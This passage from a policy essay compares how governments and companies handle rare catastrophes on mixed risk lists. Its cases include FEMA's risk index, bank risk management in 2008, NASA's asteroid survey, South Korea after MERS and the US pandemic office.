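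American plans did include testing, however. Among the 30 all-hazards capabilities in DHS's 2005 list, one covered disease investigation and laboratory testing, and another covered isolation and quarantine. The UK relied on a flu strategy that gave officials little reason to build mass testing. The United States had identified the need 15 years earlier but did not have enough capacity when it mattered. Listing a capability costs little, but laboratories, trained staff and spare supplies have to be paid for every year, including the years when nobody uses them.

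### The order to move away from all hazards

In March 2025, President Trump ordered a move away from all-hazards planning and toward a "risk-informed" approach to critical infrastructure. The order did not define "risk-informed", which usually means spending more on the risks that are most likely or would do the most harm.

All-hazards planning is compatible with using risk estimates to set priorities. A planner can train ambulance crews for any disaster and still use risk estimates to decide which city gets more crews. GAO recommended almost the same approach in 2005, when it praised the all-hazards plans but criticised DHS for funding them without a solid risk-based way to set priorities. The new policy could correct that fault if it only adds better estimates, but if officials stop building shared capabilities, they may have to buy the same ones several times under different names.

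Trump wanted the planned National Risk Register to quantify risks and inform federal budget priorities and investment by states and companies. That would give it a more direct link to spending than the British register has. Read literally, its scope of "natural and malign risks" leaves out accidents, such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. It is also unclear how well a register of risks to infrastructure would cover a pandemic, which can kill hundreds of thousands of people without damaging physical infrastructure.

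The register was due by 13 November 2025, and a National Resilience Strategy by 16 June. Neither appears to have been published by early October 2026. One possible reason is that the wider review of preparedness policy was supposed to draw on the findings of a council reviewing FEMA, and the council was late. NEMA, the state emergency managers' association, said in February 2026 that the outcome of the council's report was still unclear. The next month, the White House's *Further Continuance of the Federal Emergency Management Agency Review Council* (2026) gave the council until 29 May at the latest. But Trump had not made the register or the strategy depend on the council, so the council's delay does not fully explain why they are late.

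Meanwhile, officials made large decisions about preparedness without either document. In April 2025, seven months before the register was due, FEMA cancelled a programme that paid for work to reduce damage from future disasters. According to NEMA, a federal judge ruled in December that the cancellation was unlawful and ordered FEMA to restore it.

### What a natural hazards index leaves out

FEMA's National Risk Index, a public tool first released in 2020, scores the risk from 18 natural hazards on a common scale for every county in the United States. For each hazard, FEMA estimates the average yearly loss in dollars, including a dollar value for deaths and injuries. It then raises the result for places where people are more vulnerable, for example because of poverty, and lowers it for places better able to recover.

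Averages are useful for comparing places, but they can make very different risks look the same. Suppose hail costs one county $2 million every year, while a once-a-century flood would cost another county $200 million. Both counties have an expected loss of $2 million a year. The first can put the cost in its annual budget, but a single flood could bankrupt the second.

GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) describes how FEMA chose the 18 hazards. Officials included those that appeared in at least half of the states' plans, plus some that mattered greatly in particular regions, such as tsunamis. They left out anything that lacked national public data and anything that was not a natural hazard. Pandemics, cyber attacks, terrorism and levee failures are therefore absent, even though levee failures flooded much of New Orleans during Katrina.

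FEMA had a sensible reason for the narrow scope, because it can estimate hail damage from past records much more reliably than damage from a cyber attack. But the index can mislead people who treat it as a list of everything that could go wrong, since a county might score very low even if it lies below an old dam or beside a chemical plant.

Even for natural hazards, the scores can depend heavily on FEMA's choices. In late 2025 the agency switched its social vulnerability data to a source that its own expert group had earlier found unsuitable. Officials told GAO they wanted to align the index better with the administration's priorities. More than half of counties got a different vulnerability value, but GAO found that FEMA had not tested how the switch would affect the final risk scores. DHS says that it did enough analysis and that no more is needed because it plans no further updates.

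Maryland used the index to find communities with poor transport and a high risk of coastal flooding, where an early evacuation could save lives. But some state officials told GAO that they got little value from it and were unsure how to fit it into their planning. FEMA had published general fact sheets but had not shown users how to use a score to make a decision. By April 2025 it had completed only 14 of the 152 improvements it drew up after a public consultation two years earlier.

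### Two kinds of crowding out

Defenders of all-hazards planning can fairly say that the US government never properly tried it, because officials wrote all-hazards plans but tied most of the grants to terrorism. Different disasters also require much of the same work. DHS officials estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks were the same across their 15 scenarios, and 37 of the 54 fire, police and other departments that answered GAO's question said responding to terrorism was similar to responding to other disasters.

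Specialised tasks can still decide whether a response works, as COVID-19 testing did in 2020. Shared tasks look like better value, so an all-hazards budget will tend to favour them, and officials may need to protect money for the specialised ones. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required a separate assessment of the most extreme dangers.

Critics also worry that all-hazards planners will favour familiar disasters, and GAO's 2005 interviews give them some support. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and wanted to prepare for those first. That was sensible locally, but if every town did the same, the country might have very little equipment for a chemical or biological attack. FEMA showed a similar preference when it chose the hazards for its index, because officials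 started from those already in most states' plans.

Local officials wanted to prepare for floods, but Congress controlled the grants and had just seen nearly 3,000 people die in a terrorist attack. The money went to terrorism, which was politically urgent but rare in any one place, and Ebbert could not buy his boats. People who object to mixed lists of AI risks often fear that common harms such as biased hiring will take attention from catastrophes. In the United States after 2001, a frightening and recent kind of catastrophe instead took attention from more common disasters.

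Anthrax attacks and severe pandemics are both rare, but anthrax received more sustained attention. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, no president wanted to be unprepared for a second attack, and the government kept buying vaccine for the national stockpile. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and the government never fully replaced the stockpiled masks used during it. This difference had more to do with what politicians remembered than with how many people each threat could kill.

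## Do company risk registers catch rare, severe losses?

A company risk register can catch a rare, severe loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will. Big banks had elaborate risk processes before the 2008 financial crisis, and several still lost enormous sums on investments they had treated as among their safest. The banks that did better had managers who shared warnings across departments, questioned their own banks' asset valuations and cut back risky business early.

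### How a company fills in its register

An imaginary supermarket chain uses enterprise risk management (ERM). Its board first sets a risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The board decides that the chain can accept £40 million a year in theft, but that no single event should cost more than £300 million, because lenders could demand their money back after a larger loss.

A small risk team then asks each department what could go wrong, how likely it is and what it would cost. The team gives each risk an owner:

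| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Average cost per year | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | Certain | £30 million | £30 million | Head of stores |
| Payment system failure | 20% | £15 million | £3 million | Head of IT |
| Fatal contamination of own-brand food | 0.5% | £400 million | £2 million | Head of food safety |

The board has time for only a short list of risks. Contamination has the lowest average cost, but it is the only risk that would exceed the £300 million limit and could ruin the company. If the team reports only the top two risks by average cost, it will omit contamination.

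The choice also affects which safeguards the chain buys. Suppose extra food testing costs £3 million a year and halves the chance of contamination. It saves an average of only £1 million a year, less than it costs, but over 20 years it cuts the chance of a ruinous loss from about 9.5% to 4.9%. A board that cares about survival might gladly pay for that. The owners then report on their risks through the year, and the cycle starts again.

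### What the two main standards advise

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the dominant framework for managing corporate risk, according to Bryce's *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity* (2024). Its central idea is that taking risks is a strategic decision that can lead to gains as well as losses. Companies mostly follow one of two voluntary standards. One comes from COSO, an American group of accounting and finance bodies, which last revised its framework in 2017. The other is ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2018. Some writers of AI frameworks have since borrowed from ISO 31000.

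Both standards put rare disasters through the same process as other risks. ISO 31000 tells companies to consider likelihood and consequences together, along with the risk's complexity and their confidence in the estimate. It warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. In such cases, it recommends combining techniques.

COSO gives companies more ways to move a rare disaster up the list. After judging how severe a risk is, managers can consider how fast it would hit, how long it would last, how complicated it is, and how well the company could adapt and recover. Contaminated food would rank higher on these factors, since it could make customers ill within days and the brand might take years to recover. But managers decide how much weight each factor gets, so one company could rank contamination first and another could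 rank it last, even if both follow COSO.

### Why some banks lost less in 2007

McKinsey's *A Board perspective on enterprise risk management* points out that many companies had processes for identifying, consolidating and prioritising their risks well before the crisis. The crisis is a good test of those processes because its biggest losses came from a tail risk.

Banks had bundled American home loans, many of them to people with poor credit, into securities, then bundled pieces of those securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pays its investors in a fixed order. Investors in the "super-senior" part are paid first, so they lose money only after everyone below them has lost everything.

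In a CDO with $100 million of loans and a $70 million super-senior part, the super-senior investors lose nothing if the loans lose $20 million. If the loans lose $50 million, those investors lose $20 million, or 29% of their money. An investment like this can look safe for years and then lose value quickly. Several banks kept the super-senior parts and went on valuing them at or near full price while the underlying loans got worse.

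The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms. Seven regulators from five countries sent the firms a questionnaire, met their senior managers in November 2007 and looked for practices that distinguished the firms that had lost less by the end of that year.

How early managers raised concerns made a large difference. At some firms they did so as early as the summer of 2006, which gave those firms up to a year to sell risky assets or buy protection while it was still cheap. Senior managers at nearly all the firms were discussing the changes in the market by the first half of 2007, but that opportunity was gone by the second quarter of that year.

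The early firms shared information between departments better. Some asked their consumer lending staff how many borrowers were falling behind on payments, and used the answer to limit their CDO business. At other firms, one division knew that lending standards were slipping while another kept buying the loans. In ERM terms, the latter firms failed at the step where the risk team collects what each department knows.

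The firms that did better were also sceptical of credit rating agencies, which had given many super-senior investments their top rating. These firms built their own models to value the underlying loans. Once the market was in trouble, some made their traders sell part of a holding to find out its market price. Firms with larger losses often relied on the rating, even though they had sophisticated ways of checking borrowers elsewhere in their business.

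Several also relied too much on one number, value at risk (VaR), which estimates the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. At that level, a bank would expect less than one such day in a quarter, which has about 63 trading days. The firms reported between two and sixteen in the third quarter of 2007. When they recalculated VaR with newer data, it usually rose by 30% to 80%.

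Most of the firms nevertheless told the supervisors that their VaR systems had generally worked as expected. *Risk management the revealing hand* reports that Nassim Taleb and others took a harsher view, that almost all financial risk models failed in the crisis. Both views could be right, because a measure built from past prices can work as designed and still give no warning of something that has not happened before. The better firms knew this and compared VaR with other measures, including the total size of their holdings.

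Even the better firms were not ready for everything. Nearly all the firms underestimated in their plans how bad a cash shortage could get. Many had assumed that the worst emergency would be a problem at their own firm, but whole markets stopped working. Many big banks had expected ordinary customers to withdraw their deposits, but those deposits mostly held steady or rose slightly.

The comparison covers only eleven firms. The supervisors also already knew which firms had lost the most when they judged each firm's practices, so they may have found faults at those firms that they would have overlooked at others. They called their findings interim and published them six months before Lehman Brothers failed.

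Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that everyday risks such as petty fraud or computer failures distracted managers from the rare one. The supervisors found that firms with large unexpected losses had been under pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading market position. The pursuit of that year's profits drew attention away from the rare loss, so taking fraud off the register would not have helped.

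### Michael Power's "risk management of nothing"

In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that the 2008 financial crisis exposed faults in the design of enterprise risk management (ERM) itself. He thought ERM offered security only in some circumstances and, at worst, an illusion of it. His main complaint was that ERM follows the logic of an audit. Auditors need evidence that people followed a procedure, so companies design procedures that leave evidence.

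Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a review of Power's essay for managers, compares standard ERM to a thermostat. The company sets an acceptable level of risk, monitors the actual level and corrects it when it goes too high. This works for risks that the company already measures. At the supermarket, the head of stores can watch theft figures every week and hire guards when they rise, but has no such figures for contamination until customers fall ill.

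Staff may then spend their time on what they can document. The head of food safety could hold a signed form from every supplier without anyone asking whether a supplier might lie. Power thought this paperwork was popular partly because it was "a defence against anxiety". Imagining a disaster is unpleasant and may lead to an argument with a colleague, whereas a completed form lets everyone show that they have done their job.

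Power also objected to defining a single risk appetite for a whole company. A sales manager and an auditor at the same company will want to take different amounts of risk, and a number set by the board can hide that disagreement. He wanted companies to treat risk appetite as something that people with different values keep negotiating. That seems wise, although the company still needs to agree on a limit, because otherwise the salesperson most eager to take risks will set it.

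Power's third complaint was that ERM looks at each company separately and misses the connections between them. For example, the supervisors' comparison describes how some banks bought protection against CDO losses from specialist insurers, which on paper removed much of the risk. But the insurers had promised to cover many similar investments, so they were most likely to run out of money just when the banks needed to claim. A bank with a complete register, including an owner and a control for every risk, could still have missed this.

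Power's essay is an argument about how organisations behave. It doesn't compare companies that used ERM with companies that didn't, so we can't use it to estimate how often paperwork replaces judgment. A reader of the Eight to Late review described one anecdotal case, in which a consultant who knew nothing about the business led staff through a "ritual" of forcing risks into a matrix.

The supervisors' findings support about half of Power's case. Firms with bigger losses tended to accept the output of their main risk system without challenging it, as he would expect. However, the firms with smaller losses were better at looking at risk across the whole company, which is what enterprise risk management (ERM) is meant to achieve. The crisis is therefore better evidence against applying ERM mechanically than against putting all of a company's risks in one process.

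Power suggested that companies learn from business continuity management, the planning of how to keep an organisation running in a disaster. Continuity planners bring together people from different departments and pay more attention to how one failure leads to another. But this planning doesn't help much if everyone imagines the wrong disruption, and banks underestimated the crisis in nearly all their plans for a cash shortage, which were continuity plans of a sort.

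### Evidence from 72 American banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) provides the best evidence that risk management can reduce severe losses. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the companies' annual filings to score how strong and independent each one's risk management was in every year from 1994 to 2009.

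Their index combines six facts. Four are about the chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole company: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee that oversees risk had at least one independent director with experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

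They used a standard statistical method to combine these six facts into one index, so they did not have to decide for themselves which mattered most. The index measures whether the people in charge of risk had the rank, pay and expertise that might make others listen to them. It does not measure what was in a bank's risk register.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. For a typical bank it was 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between banks, had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year, which would reduce a 4.7% fall to about 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2%, which would bring the fall down to about 4.1%.

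They also looked at whether controls in place in 2005 and 2006 predicted how banks did in 2007 and 2008. Banks that scored higher on the index had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. A score one standard deviation higher went with 10.6% lower tail risk and an 89% higher return on assets, relative to the average for those two years. The researchers advise caution about the size of these crisis results, and the profit figure is so large that we should be wary of it.

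The effect on tail risk is useful but modest. The measure covers a bank's worst 5% of days, which occur every year and are much less rare than catastrophes. A bank could become slightly steadier on those days and still be exposed to one loss that destroys it. The crisis results are more relevant to rare disasters, but they come from a single crisis.

It is also hard to tell whether strong risk officers caused the lower risk. A bank that was already cautious might both avoid dangerous investments and pay its risk officer well. Comparing each bank with itself over time solves this problem only if the bank's culture stays the same. A cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest investments in the same year.

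To test whether stronger risk controls caused the lower risk, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at each bank's peers. Banks generally strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in American banking law. The researchers used the average improvement at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's own controls in later years. Stronger predicted controls were still linked to lower tail risk. A bank's private preferences can't explain what its peers did, so this link is more likely to be causal.

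This test works only if the improvement at similar banks had no other connection with a bank's later risk. Banks of similar size may have had similar businesses and faced similar pressure from regulators, which could have affected their risk directly. The researchers say the two explanations are very difficult to separate, and conclude only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

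It is less clear how the controls helped. Banks with stronger controls appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of them. Strong risk officers may have helped in some other way, but the study doesn't show that they kept their banks out of the investments that did the most damage.

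The study also gives little reason to think that appointing a chief risk officer is enough. In 1994, 40% of the banks had one, and all did by 2008, when many were in serious trouble. Over the period, the officer was among the bank's five highest-paid people in only about a fifth of cases. In around 69% of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in the financial industry.

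When the researchers tested the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight separately, higher pay was associated mainly with better profits in the crisis, while better oversight was associated with lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone predicted lower tail risk. A company that copied only one part of the index might therefore not reduce its tail risk.

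Banks also seem to have done little to improve their controls in response to a disaster, unlike the American government after the anthrax attacks. Those whose share prices fell most in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any more than the others did.

### Pandemics on company lists

Business leaders paid less attention to pandemics than British emergency planners did. In the World Economic Forum's survey of global risks, published in January 2020, respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. They ranked extreme weather first for likelihood and failure to act on climate change first for impact. The respondents included officials and academics as well as executives, so the survey only partly reflects what companies thought. But a company that copied the Forum's top five risks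 into its register would have left out pandemics just as Covid-19 was starting to spread.

Pandemic flu had long ranked first in the UK, and the 2026 register still has a pandemic in its top impact row. A company has reason to rank it differently, because it usually counts its own losses, while the government counts deaths across the whole country. If the imaginary supermarket has 50,000 staff, the government's old flu scenario would mean up to 10,000 of them absent at the peak. That would be a serious problem, but people would still need food, so the chain might well make more money than usual.

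A company's losses also have a limit. If the chain is worth £1 billion, a disaster that costs £1 billion and one that costs £100 billion would both bankrupt it, and its shareholders would lose the same amount. The board therefore has little financial reason to distinguish between them, even though the second would do a hundred times as much damage, nearly all of it to other people. The UK register's open-ended top impact band also fails to separate the largest disasters by size, but the register is at least meant to count harm to everyone in the country.

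This makes company registers a poor guide to how much society should spend on preventing a catastrophe. They are more useful as evidence of whether an organisation can act on a danger it has good reason to fear.

### What makes managers act on a register

The firms in the supervisors' comparison often had the same information but acted on it differently. As lenders gave up their usual protections on large corporate loans, some firms ignored their own limits and kept lending. Others reduced the number of loans they would finance, and several of these firms avoided serious trouble in that business.

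Stress tests had the same problem. They should suit rare losses because they estimate what a bank would lose in an imagined disaster, such as a collapse in house prices. But several firms that lost money had based their stress tests on the same historical data as their VaR figures, so the tests added no new information. Some also used the price history of top-rated company bonds to represent super-senior CDOs, which were too new to have much history of their own.

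Senior managers then had to believe the stress test results. Some risk managers said that the bigger the imagined shock, the less plausible their bosses found it, which is a serious obstacle to preparing for a catastrophe. The supervisors thought senior managers' support for stress tests was especially valuable when the tests revealed a weakness that would be expensive to fix.

Some of the better firms also made their trading desks pay for rare risks in advance. Suppose a desk earns $10 million a year by promising to lend a client $1 billion in an emergency. The promise costs nothing in a normal year, so the desk looks profitable. If the bank charges the desk 1.2% a year for the cash it might need, the desk pays $12 million and loses $2 million. Its manager now has a reason to stop, even without expecting an emergency. The method depends on setting the right price, though, and many firms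 had charged far too little or nothing.

The supervisors found no complaints about the independence of risk staff at any firm they visited, so independence did not separate the better firms from the others. At the firms that avoided large losses, risk staff also dealt directly with the senior managers running each business. Through this contact they learned how the traders made money, which helped them think of realistic ways the traders could lose it. One danger is that risk staff who work closely with traders may come to share their enthusiasm.

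The supervisors considered it critical that risk staff also have enough authority, but neither they nor Ellul and Yerramilli measured how often risk officers stopped a business from doing something. Pay and rank are only rough signs of that authority. Ellul and Yerramilli cite other researchers who found that mortgages defaulted less often when the lender's risk managers were relatively well paid. This fits the idea that authority matters, but careful lenders may also pay their risk managers more.

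The supermarket's register lists the head of food safety as the owner of the contamination risk. If a test on a Friday evening suggests that a popular ready meal is unsafe, she may want to remove it from every shop before the weekend. But if she first needs permission from the sales director, who will miss his target without those sales, she can't control the risk she is responsible for.

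## Do rare catastrophes fare better with a programme of their own?

Sometimes they do. The search for dangerous asteroids had a numerical target and its own funding, and astronomers have found about 95% of the largest ones. South Korea rebuilt its system for controlling infections after an outbreak of MERS in 2015 and was quick to test for Covid-19 five years later. But separate programmes don't always last. By mid-2025 nobody worked at the White House office that Congress had created to prepare for pandemics.

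The poor record of mixed lists is evidence against mixing only if governments handle rare catastrophes better through separate programmes. Even if they do, a separate programme usually has its own money, staff or legal powers, and these may explain its success more than the separate list does.

### Asteroids and a target anyone can check

In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across. The orbits of these asteroids bring them close to the Earth's, and one that size could affect the whole planet if it hit. The B612 Foundation (2024), a charity that works on asteroid detection, lists this survey as completed in 2010, about two years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 m across by 2020, which NASA missed by a wide margin.

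The figures below for the two larger sizes come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), and those for the smaller ones from the B612 Foundation.

| Size | Estimated number | Share found | Damage from an impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 920 | 95% | Worldwide effects |
| Over 140 m | 25,400 | 45% | Destruction across a region |
| 44–140 m | 500,000 | 1% | Could destroy a city |
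| 19–44 m | 2.5 million | 0.1% | Broken windows and injuries |

NASA first searched for the largest asteroids, whose impacts are the rarest and most destructive. According to Spacewatch (2026), a University of Arizona asteroid survey, an object about 20 m across probably hits the Earth every 50 to 100 years, while one about 10 km across does so every 100 million years on average. A small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. The more common impacts didn't distract astronomers from the rare ones, partly because big asteroids are brighter and easier to find.

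Most of the protection from asteroids also comes from finding them. Orbits are so regular that astronomers can usually rule out a collision for the next century once they have tracked an object for long enough. Suppose there are 1,000 large asteroids, all equally likely to hit us. If astronomers find 950 and none is on a collision course, the remaining risk for the century is about a twentieth of what it seemed before. Cataloguing the sources of other disasters rarely helps this much. For example, a complete catalogue of animal viruses would not allow anyone to predict when the next pandemic will start.

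The target made it easy to see how far behind NASA was. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that astronomers had found 24% of asteroids over 140 m by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025. In 2022 Congress told NASA to prioritise a new space telescope for the search and to report every year until it reached 90%. British officials had no similar measure for pandemics, so a minister could learn that flu ranked first but not how close the country was to being ready for it.

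But setting a target didn't secure the money to meet it. The share of targeted asteroids found rose by about two percentage points a year between 2014 and 2025, and at that pace NASA would reach 90% around 2048. Dark asteroids and those that approach from the direction of the Sun are hard to see from the ground. To find them, NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects the heat asteroids give off. The agency committed the money for it only in the 2023 financial year, 18 years after Congress set the goal. By then, funding constraints had delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

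By May 2026 the schedule had improved a little, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. The telescope should complete the search within 10 to 12 years of starting work, so even if everything goes well, NASA will not reach the 2020 target until about 2037.

The programme also has few staff. As of May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. The NASA Office of Inspector General had made much the same complaint in 2014. One observatory also needed to replace two old cameras. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed cancelling a mission to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. A dedicated budget keeps other projects from taking the money, but the government can still cut it.

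NASA has at least tied some of its actions to numbers. If an asteroid more than 10 m across has a 1% or greater chance of hitting the Earth, the planetary defence office must start a chain of warnings to the White House, Congress and other agencies. An asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, and NASA sent the warnings without anyone having to decide whether mentioning the danger would be embarrassing or politically convenient. More observations the next month reduced the estimated chance to almost nothing.

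Unlike the search for asteroids, the effort to build a working defence against them had no target with a deadline. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and changed its orbit. But The Washington Times (2026) reported after a talk by a senior NASA official that humanity had no way to deflect the thousands of dangerous asteroids that astronomers have yet to find.

### South Korea after MERS

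South Korea's 2015 hospital outbreak of MERS had 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, so people kept visiting them without knowing the danger, and the public was furious.

Parliament then changed the infectious disease law to let investigators trace patients' movements through phone location and card payments, and to require the government to tell the public which places patients had visited. The head of the national disease control agency was promoted to vice-minister. Regulators also gained a way to approve new tests in an emergency, so hospitals would not have to wait for the usual review.

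South Korea confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later, health officials met companies that could make tests, and regulators approved the first commercial kit on 4 February. The United States confirmed its first case at almost the same time but lacked a reliable supply of tests for most of February. By the end of February, when an outbreak at a church in Daegu pushed South Korea's daily cases to about 900, the country could test more than 10,000 people a day. Daily cases fell to around 100 within weeks, without a national lockdown.

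By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths in a population of 52 million. The UK had recorded more than 70,000 in a population of 67 million, a death rate about 60 times as high.

The new laws and tests may not be the only reason South Korea had few Covid-19 deaths in 2020. People who remembered MERS were quick to wear masks and more willing to let officials track them, and those officials remembered how angry the public had been in 2015. Taiwan and Hong Kong had both suffered badly from SARS in 2003, and both also had few deaths in 2020. But recent experience of an outbreak was not enough by itself. SARS had killed 44 people in Canada, mostly around Toronto, yet Canada's Covid-19 death rate in 2020 was more than 20 times South Korea's. Such experience was not essential either. New Zealand had no SARS or MERS outbreak and recorded only 25 Covid-19 deaths that year,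 though being a remote island country that could close its borders helped.

Most plausibly, MERS created the political will for change and the new laws then preserved it for five years. That is too short a period to tell whether South Korea would have kept its system in good order for 20 quiet years. The American stockpile went without replacement masks for about ten years.

South Korea was also lucky that its previous outbreak was MERS. MERS and Covid-19 are both coronavirus diseases, so a system built around testing and tracing was useful for both. Flu usually passes from one person to the next more quickly, which leaves contact tracers less time to reach people before they infect others. If the 2020 pandemic had been a fast-moving flu, the British plan would have looked better and the South Korean one worse.

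South Korea's general disaster law covers infectious diseases alongside fires and collapsing buildings. The country gave infectious disease its own agency, legal powers and test approvals without taking it off this common list, so the case is not really an example of a separate list.

### A list of catastrophes only

The US Congress came closer to a separate list when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. The act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of dangers that could seriously set back civilisation or cause human extinction in the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried out the assessment at a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for the Department of Homeland Security.

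They covered six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter summary, says that the overall risk has risen in recent years and will probably rise further in the coming decade. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are not part of that increase.

This list has no snowstorms or power cuts to compete with the catastrophes, but its entries are still hard to separate. The assessment considers how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, which are close to other entries. It also considers how AI could disrupt governments, economies and infrastructure, and whether humans could lose power over their own affairs worldwide, which is close to what other lists call loss of control. If someone used AI to design a virus, an official could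 reasonably file the danger under AI or under pandemics, and somebody would still have to decide which department was responsible.

The researchers also could not discuss catastrophic AI risks without discussing ordinary faults. They note that errors in AI systems can be hard to detect and correct. Such errors could lead a hospital to send one patient the wrong bill or an army to misread a radar signal. An AI list limited to catastrophes would therefore still have to address some causes of everyday harm.

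The assessment's effect is harder to judge. The act also called for a strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test it, but it is unclear how far officials have got with either. Congress did receive a report, but Britain's experience with pandemic flu shows the danger of treating a thorough document as preparation.

### An office with a legal mandate and no staff

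After Covid-19, Congress passed a law creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the White House. Because it was set up by law, the office should have been better protected. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, the director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness, helps coordinate work across the federal government, and must lead a regular working group that includes the health, defence and homeland security departments. On paper, this fixed one of the main faults that Hallett found in Britain, where the health department was responsible for the risk but couldn't make other departments act on it.

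Accounts differ on the size of the White House pandemic preparedness office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, while one of the office's former leaders, writing for Think Global Health, counts more than 20. Six employees remained when the Trump administration took over in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June.

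It is also unclear whether the pandemic office had a director that year. NOTUS describes Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, as the administration's choice to lead the office. The article in Think Global Health says he never took that job and ran a biosecurity team at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. He resigned in July 2025 in any case, and the pandemic office stayed empty for about a year.

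A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions" with the agencies. The work may have continued elsewhere, and staff numbers alone aren't enough to rule that out. But some of it was clearly late. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90 to 180 days. More than a year later, officials hadn't released the rules. A former official blamed high turnover among staff working on the issue.

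In early July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner, a doctor and health official, in charge of the office. She was its only reported employee and its first in a year. By then Ebola was spreading widely in the Democratic Republic of Congo and hantavirus had broken out on a cruise ship, and the White House said she was there to help with the response to "multiple ongoing outbreaks". Congress had created the office to prepare for pandemics, but the administration staffed it again because of diseases that were already spreading.

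Dr. Sara Brenner ran the pandemic office only briefly. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that the administration named her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration on 30 November 2026. It was unclear who would run the pandemic office after her.

The same neglect affected work on biological weapons. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, says that up to 30 experts worked on biological security at the White House under President Biden, but that at times nobody did so full time under Trump. Officials showed more interest after fears grew that AI could help people make such weapons, and OpenAI repeatedly briefed the White House and several agencies. The White House said its commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing".

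An office like this is easy to neglect partly because the disaster it prepares for is unlikely in any one year. The article in Think Global Health cites an expert estimate that the chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 within a decade is greater than one in four. A one in four chance over a decade is about 3% a year if the risk is constant. If a president leaves the office empty for a year, there is therefore about a 97% chance that no such pandemic will start in that time, and voters may never notice the vacancy.

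One of the better arguments for mixing risks is that a team which also deals with floods shows its worth every year. Cutting it would do visible harm, and its staff get regular practice. A team that works only on severe pandemics may go decades without showing that anyone needs it. Frequent use does not fully protect a team, since FEMA lost money and staff in the years before Hurricane Katrina even though hurricanes come every summer, but FEMA did still have staff when Katrina hit.

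### Do preparedness scores predict deaths?

These programmes would be easier to judge if we could score preparation in advance. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019, tried to do this for 195 countries. Its researchers answered 140 questions about each country, on topics such as its laboratories, health system and whether it rehearsed its emergency plans. They ranked the United States first, the UK second, South Korea ninth and New Zealand thirty-fifth.

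Covid-19 arrived within months. By the end of 2020, the top two countries had each recorded more than 1,000 deaths per million people, compared with about five per million in New Zealand.

Early studies of many countries also found no sign that a high score protected people. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which covers deaths up to 1 July 2020, reports a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship was weak, and countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths, not fewer. The correlation was similar, 0.37, for scores based on the World Health Organization's reviews of countries' readiness.

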